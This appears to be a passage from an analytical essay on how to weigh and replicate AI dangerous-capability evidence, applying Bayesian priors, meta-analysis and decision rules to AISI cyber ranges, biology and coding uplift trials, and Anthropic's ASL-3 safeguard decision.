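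### From no successes to success in every completed run

AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, is a good test of these methods because the change between generations was abrupt. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin gives the following results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
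|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the models, which had extra access at the start because of the set-up error and faced no active defenders. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also notes that the results don't show what the public versions would do, because the safeguards were off.

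Suppose earlier models had failed on this network 90 times. After GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes, counting those failures in full would give a 12.5% chance of success on a thirteenth attempt. Counting them at one tenth would give 57%, which is still far too low. The mixture prior gives 93%, the same as ignoring the failures, because twelve straight successes are almost impossible if the old failures are relevant. A fixed discount gives the old failures the same weight whatever the new results are, so it seems a bad choice whenever a jump in capability is possible.

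A trend wouldn't have predicted this result with any confidence, because trends average over many tasks. The rise from 27% to 59% on Irregular's attack scenarios could mean that every scenario became somewhat easier, or that about a third of them went from never solved to always solved while the rest stayed the same. The average would be the same in both cases, so it can't show which tasks will go from unsolved to solved.

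Long tasks are especially likely to flip. The Last Ones, for example, is an attack with 32 steps. If the steps are independent and one failure ends the attempt, a model that completes each step 90% of the time will finish the whole attack only 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 72% of the time. A fairly ordinary improvement in the underlying skill can therefore cause a jump in the final score.

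Past generations could still provide a rough prior for a flip. On Irregular's attack scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 73% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 41%, so the new generation eliminated about 44% of the failures. On a separate set of challenges using real software and hardware, it eliminated 57% of the failures in the easy tier, 18% in the medium tier and 27% in the hard tier. Neither model solved anything in the top tier. A team can't use these figures as a prior for GPT-6 Astra, since they include its own results, but it could use them for the next generation. Judging by these figures, a new model often succeeds where its predecessor failed, so a prior of 1% would usually be too low.

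The repeated successes on Zero Energy rule out luck as the main explanation. If the two Astra models are exchangeable, pooling their 23 successes raises the lower end of the 95% credible interval for the success rate from 75% to 86%, assuming a uniform prior. These figures count only completed runs, so GPT-6 Astra's rate could be lower if its other runs stopped for reasons related to its performance.

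GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts add less evidence than they would alone, because a closely related model had already succeeded in all 11 of its attempts. Under a uniform prior, the chance of 12 successes in 12 attempts is .08 before any results and .50 after the earlier model's 11 successes. Both models also come from OpenAI and faced the same network without defenders, so their agreement provides little evidence about other companies' models or other networks.

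Soon after the surprising result on The Last Ones in April, a model from a second developer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, became the next to finish that range. AISI took this as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the same rate as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. AISI also expects to test other developers' models on its newer ranges. A success on Zero Energy by one of those models would be better evidence of a general advance than a thirteenth success by GPT-6.2 Astra.

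## Uplift trials: single studies against pooled estimates

Another run on Zero Energy costs a few hundred dollars, but repeating an uplift trial means recruiting new people. The second trial also usually differs from the first in its tasks, participants and AI models. To forecast the second trial's result, researchers need to know the average uplift across trials and how much uplift varies between trials.

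### Averaging trials that differ

**Random-effects meta-analysis** estimates both the mean true effect, μ, and its standard deviation across trials, τ, which is the heterogeneity that Killeen added to p-rep. It treats each trial's true effect as a draw from a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation. As in Killeen's formula, each estimate has variance σ² + τ², and each trial is weighted in the average in proportion to 1 / (σ² + τ²).

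Suppose four more teams run the invented trial, which found an uplift of 20 points with a standard error of 10. They find uplifts of 24, 8, −4 and −8 points, so the average of all five is 8 points. Sampling error alone would give the estimates a variance of about 100, but their variance is 200. The other 100 is the estimate of τ², which makes τ 10 points. I² is the share of variation that sampling error doesn't explain, and here it is 50%.

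| What the interval describes | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average true effect, μ | 200 / 5 = 40 | −4 to 20 points |
| True effect in the next trial | 40 + 100 = 140 | −15 to 31 points |
| Result of the next eighty-person trial | 140 + 100 = 240 | −22 to 38 points |

The chance that a sixth trial finds a positive uplift is .70, well below the .92 that p-rep gave from the first trial alone.

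Running more trials mainly narrows the interval for the average uplift, μ. After 500 trials, researchers would know μ to within about a point, but the true uplift in the next trial could still be anywhere from −12 to 28 points. Anyone who reads the interval for μ as a forecast of the next trial will therefore be overconfident. Even a trial with 8,000 people, which would have a standard error of 1 point, would count only about twice as much as a trial with 80, because it is still a single draw from the distribution of true effects.

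Five trials are also too few to estimate τ precisely. Its true value could plausibly be anything from 0 to about 39 points, and the intervals in the table don't include this uncertainty.

### A reassuring surprise

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of making a virus. It randomly chose 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had access only to the internet. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

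The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). A one-sided test for a benefit from AI gave P = .759.

The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, and Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. P-rep's formula gives only about a .60 chance that a repeat of the same size would again find the AI group behind.

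Among the individual tasks, AI seemed to help most with cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without. The one-sided p-value was .059, which converts to a p-rep of about .87. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, the p-value was .025, and p-rep was .92. But dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Cell culture also had the most favourable result of several tasks, so even .87 is probably too high.

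The trial was too small to answer its main question because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

They then combined all five tasks in a hierarchical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a new task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance that the true ratio was above 1. Participants with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. This is weaker evidence than the same result on 22 independent steps would be, because the same people appear at every step and someone who gets further on one step is likely to reach the next.

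The trial found no significant benefit on its main outcome, but the best guess from all of its data is that AI helped somewhat. This pooled estimate calls for caution because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and because it covers only one trial. Its interval accounts for differences between tasks but not between teams, laboratories or groups of novices.

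*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) gave a further reason not to extend the result to newer models. Some people had attributed the lack of uplift to a shortage of hands-on skill, which text from an AI model can't easily supply. The original analysis of one task supported this, since 56 participants with AI had apparently completed a planning step correctly but only 12 finished the task. The reanalysis, based on participants' notebooks, found that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. If so, as many as 41% of those with a workable approach finished the task, compared with 21% on the original count. The AI models had often given wrong advice at the planning step, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

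### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main outcome while the trial was still under way (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks, and the last column divides the second figure by the first.

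| Group | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Superforecasters' predictions were closest to the actual success rates. Virologists' were furthest away, greatly overestimating how often novices would succeed. But the virologists' forecasts implied the smallest uplift ratio, almost the same as the 1.32 that the hierarchical model later estimated for the core tasks, so they may have been the least wrong about how much AI would help novices.

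The trial is strong evidence against the forecast success rates but much weaker evidence against the forecast ratio. If 27% of people with AI could complete the core tasks, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would be less than one in a million. But the observed ratio of 0.79 is only about 3.4 times as probable if AI makes no difference as it is if AI multiplies success by 2.25. This calculation assumes that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve, which is a rough approximation with only nine successes. Someone who was 80% sure of that much uplift before the trial, with no effect as the only alternative, should still be about 54% sure of it.

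A reassuring result with a Bayes factor of 3.4 shouldn't convince people who had good reasons to expect uplift, just as an alarming result of the same strength wouldn't convince many sceptics. The trial provides stronger evidence against very large effects, because both the main outcome and the pooled analysis have an upper limit of 2.62, well below the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a safety concern.

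Forecasters seem to have updated sensibly about the overall danger after hearing the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

The forecasters' predictions for a repeat look less sensible. For a 2026 trial with newer models, Parry and colleagues report a median forecast of 7% success with AI, and half of the forecasters gave figures between 6% and 7.5%. Each forecaster may have been less certain than this narrow range suggests, but the 95% interval for the original 5.2% runs from about 2% to 13%, even for the same models. Forecasters who had expected 27% appear to have moved almost all the way to the observed result, much as p-rep centres its forecast on the first study's result.

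### Computer tasks and laboratory tasks

Zhang and colleagues found a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy on computer-based biology tasks, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This doesn't overlap with the interval from the laboratory trial's pooled analysis, whose upper end is 2.62. Newer AI can't easily explain the difference, because participants in both trials could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

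A random-effects meta-analysis would average the two ratios to about 2.5, with an interval from 0.9 to 7. That average describes neither trial, and it wouldn't help forecast a third, because the true ratio in the next trial could be anywhere from 0.4 to 14. This range would be even wider if it included uncertainty in τ.

The trials seem to measure different things. AI models are best at answering questions on a computer, and models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so a novice could improve a lot by copying the model's answers. In the laboratory, participants had to recognize bad advice and carry out the good advice by hand. AI could easily quadruple accuracy on the questions while helping little in the laboratory.

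Even the ratios aren't directly comparable, because the highest possible ratio depends on how many people succeed without AI. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of people without AI succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio would have been 1.81 even if everyone with AI had succeeded.

The computer-based trial also had few participants for its eight sets of tasks. Ten people without a science background answered six sets of questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with a technical background typically did one programming task each. With many answers from each of the ten novices, the trial can estimate fairly precisely how much AI helped them, but less precisely how much it would help other novices.

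A third trial was too small to settle the matter. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a three-day task. On the first attempt, three of five succeeded with AI and one of five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without.

The first-attempt ratio is 3, with a rough interval from 0.5 to 20, which includes the estimates from both larger trials. P-rep is .84 using the ordinary bell-curve formula and .67 using an exact test for small counts. With five people in each group, the choice of formula matters more than any information p-rep could provide about the effect. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, including those without AI.

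Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and samples will be too small. They would rather record in detail where participants succeed and fail, and get more information from each person by letting everyone attempt each stage even after failing the one before. In the larger laboratory trial, for example, some participants never reached virus production because they hadn't first succeeded at cell culture. But a safety team needs an estimate of how much AI helps as well as a description of how it helps.

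They also prefer a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any uplift will be obvious. This works if the uplift is large, but with a modest uplift hardly anyone succeeds in either group, as happened in the larger trial.

### A slowdown that became a speedup

Researchers have rarely tried to repeat an uplift trial, but METR did with its study of software developers. The first trial, from early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). This result, which corresponds to a p-rep of .94, surprised almost everyone, including the developers.

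METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates were in the opposite direction from the first trial's, but neither was significant.

The reversal doesn't show that the first result was a fluke, because better AI tools could have turned a real slowdown into a real speedup. The second trial also had serious problems. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR therefore considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

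TFD's outside analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. A rough adjustment for the missing people and tasks raised the overall estimate to 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured large speedups, so the 20% figure illustrates how much selection could matter and shouldn't be used as a best guess.

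Heterogeneity would have been a good reason to doubt a forecast of .94 even before the second trial. One trial isn't enough to estimate τ, but a reanalysis of the first METR trial used an estimate from collections of medical and economic trials. The next table converts the reanalysis's results to changes in the time taken, so positive numbers mean that AI slowed developers down.

| Source of the borrowed τ | Average effect across studies | True effect in the next study | Chance that the average is a slowdown |
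|---|---|---|---|
| Medical trials | −37% to +132% | −58% to +230% | 79% |
| Economic trials | −55% to +193% | −71% to +351% | 72% |

The range from −55% to +193% is for the average effect. The range for a new study's true effect is wider, and sampling error would widen the range for its measured result further. On these assumptions, a speedup in the second trial would have been unsurprising even if AI hadn't improved.

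These ranges are probably too wide to be useful for planning, since few people expect AI to make developers take four times as long. They also depend on how similar uplift trials are to the trials that supplied τ. The economic figures come from only six meta-analyses, and none of the borrowed data concern AI. But setting τ to zero, as most users of p-rep did, is harder to defend than using either row of the table.

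Adding the same allowance to the laboratory trial's pooled ratio of 1.42, using a typical τ from the economic trials, widens the range for another team's trial from 0.74–2.62 to about 0.5–4. A fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models would still be surprising, but a doubling or a small negative effect wouldn't be.

METR (2025) had recognized that its first trial gave stronger evidence that the forecasts were wrong than for the headline slowdown. The interval for the slowdown almost reached zero, but it was far from the speedups that developers and experts had forecast. The laboratory trial also provides better evidence that the forecasts were wrong than that AI had no effect.

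### How few trials there are to pool

By mid-2026, a broad but unsystematic search had found 11 trials that compared people with and without AI on biology tasks. Only two took place in a physical laboratory, the 153-person trial and the ten-person pilot. Neither tested people with laboratory experience, who might do more with an AI model's advice.

Two trials are too few to measure heterogeneity. The usual formula would put τ at zero for this pair, because the pilot's estimate is so uncertain that chance could easily explain the difference between the two results. The pilot was too small to reveal any variation between laboratories, so a τ of zero would not be evidence that uplift hardly varies between them.

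Persuasion research has more data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from only seven studies, with 17,422 participants. The studies compared AI-written messages or AI conversations with human ones, so they don't measure how much AI helps a human persuader. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093.

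The effects varied considerably between studies (I² = 76%), even though the pooled estimate looks like a precise finding of no difference. If the 12 estimates count about equally, τ is roughly 0.11, and the true difference in the next study could be anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.25. AI was probably more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others.

The number of participants also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Two of the seven studies supplied 72% of them. The number of studies matters more than the total number of participants for estimating how much results vary between settings.

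Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the subject and people's ability to reply to the persuader explained the variation between studies. None of these made a significant difference alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation. The combined analysis fitted five differences to 12 estimates, and the authors warn that it may have fitted noise rather than real patterns. Using it to predict persuasion in a new setting would be a considerable risk.

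Unpublished trials make the pools smaller and less reliable. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them. The interviewees discussed 16 studies and didn't expect to publish three of them because of security or commercial concerns. A pooled estimate from public trials will be too low if alarming results are more likely to stay secret, or too high if companies withhold unexciting ones, and readers can't tell from the public results which has happened.

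The median study in those interviews had 110 participants. In a trial of that size with success rates of 20% and 40%, the standard error would be 8.5 points, only slightly below the 10 points in the invented trial.

### Errors that pooling leaves in place

Paskov and colleagues sort the problems their experts described into three kinds. Threats to construct validity mean a trial doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Threats to internal validity mean something other than access to AI may have caused the difference between the groups. Threats to external validity mean the result may not apply to other people, settings or times. The table matches some of these problems to the trials already described.

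| Problem | Kind of validity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI changes during the trial | Construct, internal | Laboratory participants gained access to two new models partway through |
| People in the comparison group use AI | Internal | Four of the 76 in the laboratory trial reported occasional use |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Internal, external | All of the trials above that gave people AI tools |
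| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Internal, external | 40% of the laboratory AI group never uploaded an image |
| Recruits differ from the people of concern | External | 81% of laboratory participants were undergraduates |
| The tasks cover only some routes to harm | Construct | The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials |

Most of these problems also exist in medicine and economics. Paskov and colleagues, drawing on the experts' accounts, classify only the first as specific to AI systems, because a company can change a model during a trial without telling anyone. A drug doesn't normally change during a trial.

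Pooling helps with problems that vary from trial to trial. If participants in some trials are more skilled with AI than those in others, uplift will vary, τ will rise and the forecast for the next trial will widen, as it should. But a problem that affects every trial in the same way shifts the average without increasing τ. For example, volunteers always know whether they have AI, and none of them is really trying to cause harm. Even a hundred such trials with similar results could therefore misestimate how much AI would help a determined attacker.

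One of the laboratory trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), doubts that anyone yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. The trial could underestimate them because participants may not have learned to use AI well in eight weeks, and because other people may later build tools that make the same models more useful. It could also overestimate them because it supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to arrange.

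Another difficulty is how long trials take. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. The author recommends a new trial about every six months to check the faster tests that companies run on each model. A regular series would show whether uplift was increasing. But if the same team ran every trial in the same way, the series would provide little evidence of how much results vary between teams.

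The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that developers keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers, and that different teams share standard tasks. Both would make trials easier to combine. According to METR, adding another AI model to a trial is fairly simple once the participants are in place. A repeat of the laboratory trial could therefore give one group a mid-2025 model, another a current model and a third only the internet. If the group with the mid-2025 model again did no better than the internet-only group, but the group with the current model did much better, the newer model would probably explain the change. If the repeat tested only the current model, a large uplift could equally well come from the new participants or laboratory.

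## Acting on a result before it is replicated

Repeating the laboratory trial would take months, but a company with a finished AI model usually has a few weeks at most before release, so it has to choose its safeguards before anyone knows whether an alarming result was right. It can have good reason to act on the result even if it thinks the result is probably false, just as most people who buy fire insurance don't expect a fire.

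### The rule for acting

Let p be the probability that the finding is real, H the harm that acting would avert if it is, and C the cost of acting, in the same units as H. Acting pays when

p × H > C

A reader who put the chance of a real effect at 5% before the invented trial put it at 9% afterward. At 9%, acting is worthwhile if the harm it would avert is more than about 11 times the downside of acting. A team that won't act until it is 90% sure is treating the harm averted as only 1.1 times the downside.

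The rule depends on the probability that the finding is real, which can differ greatly from the probability that a replication would agree with it. Someone who used the trial's p-rep of .92 instead would act whenever the harm averted was at least 1.1 times the cost of acting.

*When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?* (Djulbegovic and Hozo, 2007) gives an equivalent rule for medicine. Acting on a finding is justified if its probability of being true exceeds 1 / (1 + r), where r is the net benefit of acting on a true finding divided by the net harm of acting on a false one. The paper's example is a trial in oesophageal cancer that doctors stopped early, after enrolling 121 of a planned 150 patients. By then 88% of the patients on radiotherapy alone had died, compared with 59% of those who also had chemotherapy. The combined treatment had killed 2%. The ratio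 was (88 − 59 − 2) / 2 = 13.5, so the threshold was 7%.

If two thirds of the patients with life-threatening side effects also died, deaths from treatment would rise to 12%, the ratio would fall to 1.4, and the threshold would rise to about 41%. A safety team's threshold is even harder to set. The team can estimate what safeguards cost, but the harm they prevent depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how far they would get.

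### Killeen's decision theory

In *Beyond statistical inference*, Killeen proposed a broader theory, mainly for editors deciding what to publish. It calculates an effect's expected value from the probability of replicating it and the value assigned to each effect size. Significance tests are the special case in which only replicability counts, whatever the effect's size. Killeen found that this case implies that the harm of a false positive is roughly ten times the benefit of a true positive. P-rep gives a similar ratio at p = .05, where it makes a repeat 11 times as likely to agree in sign as to disagree.

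Killeen also ranked the four possible outcomes by how much journals seem to value them, with true positives first, then true negatives, false negatives and false positives. He described a missed effect as "primarily a matter of chagrin for the scientist". For dangerous capabilities, false negatives should rank below false positives, because a missed danger could kill people, while a false alarm mostly wastes money and causes inconvenience. A safety team that uses the usual .05 cutoff is therefore applying priorities close to the opposite of its own.

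The theory's other weakness is its reliance on p-rep. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, works through a case that makes the problem clear. A company can pay $10,000 for an innovation of uncertain benefit. Its prior for the benefit is a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of $100,000. If τ is that spread and σ is the standard error of an experiment, the company should go ahead when

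estimated benefit > C × (1 + σ²/τ²)

The estimate has to exceed $10,100 if its standard error is $10,000, and $20,000 if its standard error is $100,000. Under a flat prior, τ is infinite and the last term disappears, so the company should go ahead whenever the estimate exceeds the cost, however noisy the experiment was.

Killeen's theory has the same fault if an effect's value is proportional to its size, because p-rep centres its forecast on the observed effect. Suppose safeguards are justified only if the expected uplift is at least 15 points. Under a flat prior, an estimate of 20 points would justify them whether the trial had eight people or 8,000. With a prior spread of 10 points, the estimate shrinks to about 2 points for eight people, 10 for eighty and 19.8 for 8,000, so only the largest trial would justify them.

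This objection no longer applies to the theory if an informative prior replaces the flat one. The theory's main idea, that a decision should depend on both the probability and the size of an effect, doesn't require p-rep. Gelman similarly objects that significance cutoffs suit only a "weird utility function" that values a gain of a billion dollars no more than a gain of 50 cents. The simple rule above also ignores size, because it assigns the same harm to every real effect. A more careful version would use the expected uplift. For the reader who gives the effect a 9% chance of being real and expects 10 points of uplift if it is, that is only 0.9 points.

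### When a second trial is worth its price

A second trial is useful only if some possible result would change the decision. The next table starts from the 9% posterior and gives the value of more information as a multiple of C, the cost of acting. It assumes for now that waiting does no harm.

| Harm averted, as a multiple of cost | Best choice now | Value of knowing for certain | Value of another eighty-person trial |
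|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | don't act | 0.09 | under 0.01 |
| 5 | don't act | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 11 | nearly even | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 20 | act | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 50 | act | 0.91 | 0 |

The trial is most valuable when the choice is close. In the last row it has no value, because even the most reassuring result would leave a 3% chance that the effect is real, and acting is the better choice whenever that chance is above 2%.

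Lakens (2018) argues that anyone who skips a replication because of its high price has to show that the benefits don't justify it. Suppose the safeguards would cost $10 million and a second trial would cost $1.9 million, as the laboratory trial did. In the row for 11, the second trial would be worth about $3.2 million, so the team should run it. In the rows for 5 and 20, it would be worth $1 million or less, which is below its cost. Rerunning a model on AISI's hardest network is so much cheaper that it would be worth doing before almost any serious decision.

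Waiting usually carries some risk. If a trial takes a year, the company has to decide whether to have safeguards on during that year, and it can apply the same rule to that year's harm and cost. At a ratio of 20, it should turn them on, run the trial if it is cheap enough, and remove them if the result is sufficiently reassuring. At a ratio of 5, it should leave them off until a result justifies them. Either way, the company can act and retest at the same time if it can reverse its decision.

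Some decisions can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Suppose publishing now would bring a benefit of 10 units, publishing after a year would bring 9, and publishing a dangerous model would do 50 units of harm. If there is a 9% chance that the model is dangerous, publishing now has an expected value of 10 − 0.09 × 50 = 5.5. Waiting a year for a conclusive test and publishing only if the model is safe has an expected value of 0.91 × 9 ≈ 8.2. Waiting is better, even though publishing now would do more good than harm on average.

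Luca Righetti, who worked on the laboratory trial, makes a similar distinction in a post for METR. Righetti thinks companies could release models between twice-yearly trials if they keep the weights private, because they can tighten safeguards later. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails if nobody can undo the release, the stakes are too high, or the next trial is too far away.

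### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic faced this kind of decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required them if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below this capability threshold.

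Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks used as substitutes for weapons work, including some about acquiring viruses. It also reports that experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 saw more concerning behaviour, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that Opus 4 was also better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons.

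These comparisons showed that Opus 4 was more capable than its predecessor, but Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said only that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and it was still evaluating the model at release. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

The policy therefore didn't require a replication before Anthropic acted. One alarming result could be enough if it left the company unable to conclude that the model was safely below the threshold. To remove the protections, Anthropic would have to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold. This favours caution, but the policy didn't specify how small the probability of danger had to be before the company could rule it out. If the policy is taken literally, a noisy enough test would trigger the protections for almost any model.

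Anthropic also kept the downsides of acting fairly small. The main safeguard was a set of AI classifiers that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate requests and to need moderately more computing power. Vetted users could get exemptions, and the company said it might return to the old protections if the new ones proved unnecessary. The release also included more than a hundred security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal.

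In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight companies' biological tests. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, yet judged the activation of ASL-3 "largely justified" because the risk was plausible and hard to rule out. These judgements are consistent under the rule for acting. For example, if the harm averted would be a thousand times the burden of the safeguards, a probability above 0.1% is enough to justify them.

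Ho and Berg mostly argue that a high score means little. A model that does badly on a biology benchmark is probably not very dangerous, but one that does well might still be of little use in a laboratory. Anthropic's uplift trial was also hard to interpret. Anthropic set one threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain whether scores could exceed 100%. The trial was largely text-based, so it didn't test hands-on skill.

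Whether a company finds an alarming result also depends on how much it tests. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but they couldn't tell how it would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial. A policy of acting on alarming results gives companies a reason not to look for them. This is part of why Ho and Berg suggest placing more trust in outside evaluators.

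The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Opus 4, lowers the probability that the ASL-3 protections were necessary. But the trial didn't rule out a substantial benefit from AI, and Anthropic didn't have the results in May 2025, so they are a poor reason to call the decision a mistake.

### False alarms and early preparation

A team that always acts at a probability of 9% will be wrong about ten times in eleven. Each decision may still be sensible, but people who see ten false alarms may ignore the next one. This loss of credibility is a downside of acting, although it's hard to estimate. Safeguards also block some scientists' legitimate questions, and this does more harm as models become more useful for research.

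In medicine, acting on early results has sometimes harmed patients. Djulbegovic and Hozo give the example of stem cell transplants for breast cancer, which tens of thousands of women received based on early trials. The treatment was toxic and expensive, and randomized trials later found that it did more harm than conventional chemotherapy, with no added benefit.

They suggest a second threshold for people who can tolerate only limited regret. If r is the share of the net benefit that someone is willing to lose by being wrong, the probability must also exceed 1 − r × (benefit / harm). In the pessimistic version of the cancer trial, the ratio of benefit to harm was 1.4 and the chance that the combined treatment was better was 80%. With r at 10%, the threshold rises from 41% to 86%, which is above 80%, so the doctors should have continued the trial. A safety team could use the same formula to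 limit false alarms, but it would then sometimes leave people exposed to a danger that it would have acted on under the simple rule.

Righetti argues in the METR post that companies should develop safeguards before trials show a need for them. Classifiers like Anthropic's probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waits for a conclusive trial before starting work would have to delay its release or rush out untested safeguards. Early use also lets developers find weaknesses and block fewer legitimate questions, which makes later false alarms less harmful.

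This is a stronger argument for building safeguards early than for switching them on for everyone. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic paid outsiders to try to defeat the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, a model that didn't require them. A company can learn a lot from that kind of test without restricting its customers.

Righetti also recommends thinking in advance about which results should trigger the safeguards. Suppose a team starts with a 2% chance of a real effect, assumes a spread of 10 points for real effects, and estimates that the safeguards would avert harm worth 20 times their cost if the effect is real. It should act once the probability of a real effect passes 5%, which in an eighty-person trial takes a measured uplift of about 23 points. The invented trial's 20 points would fall just short.
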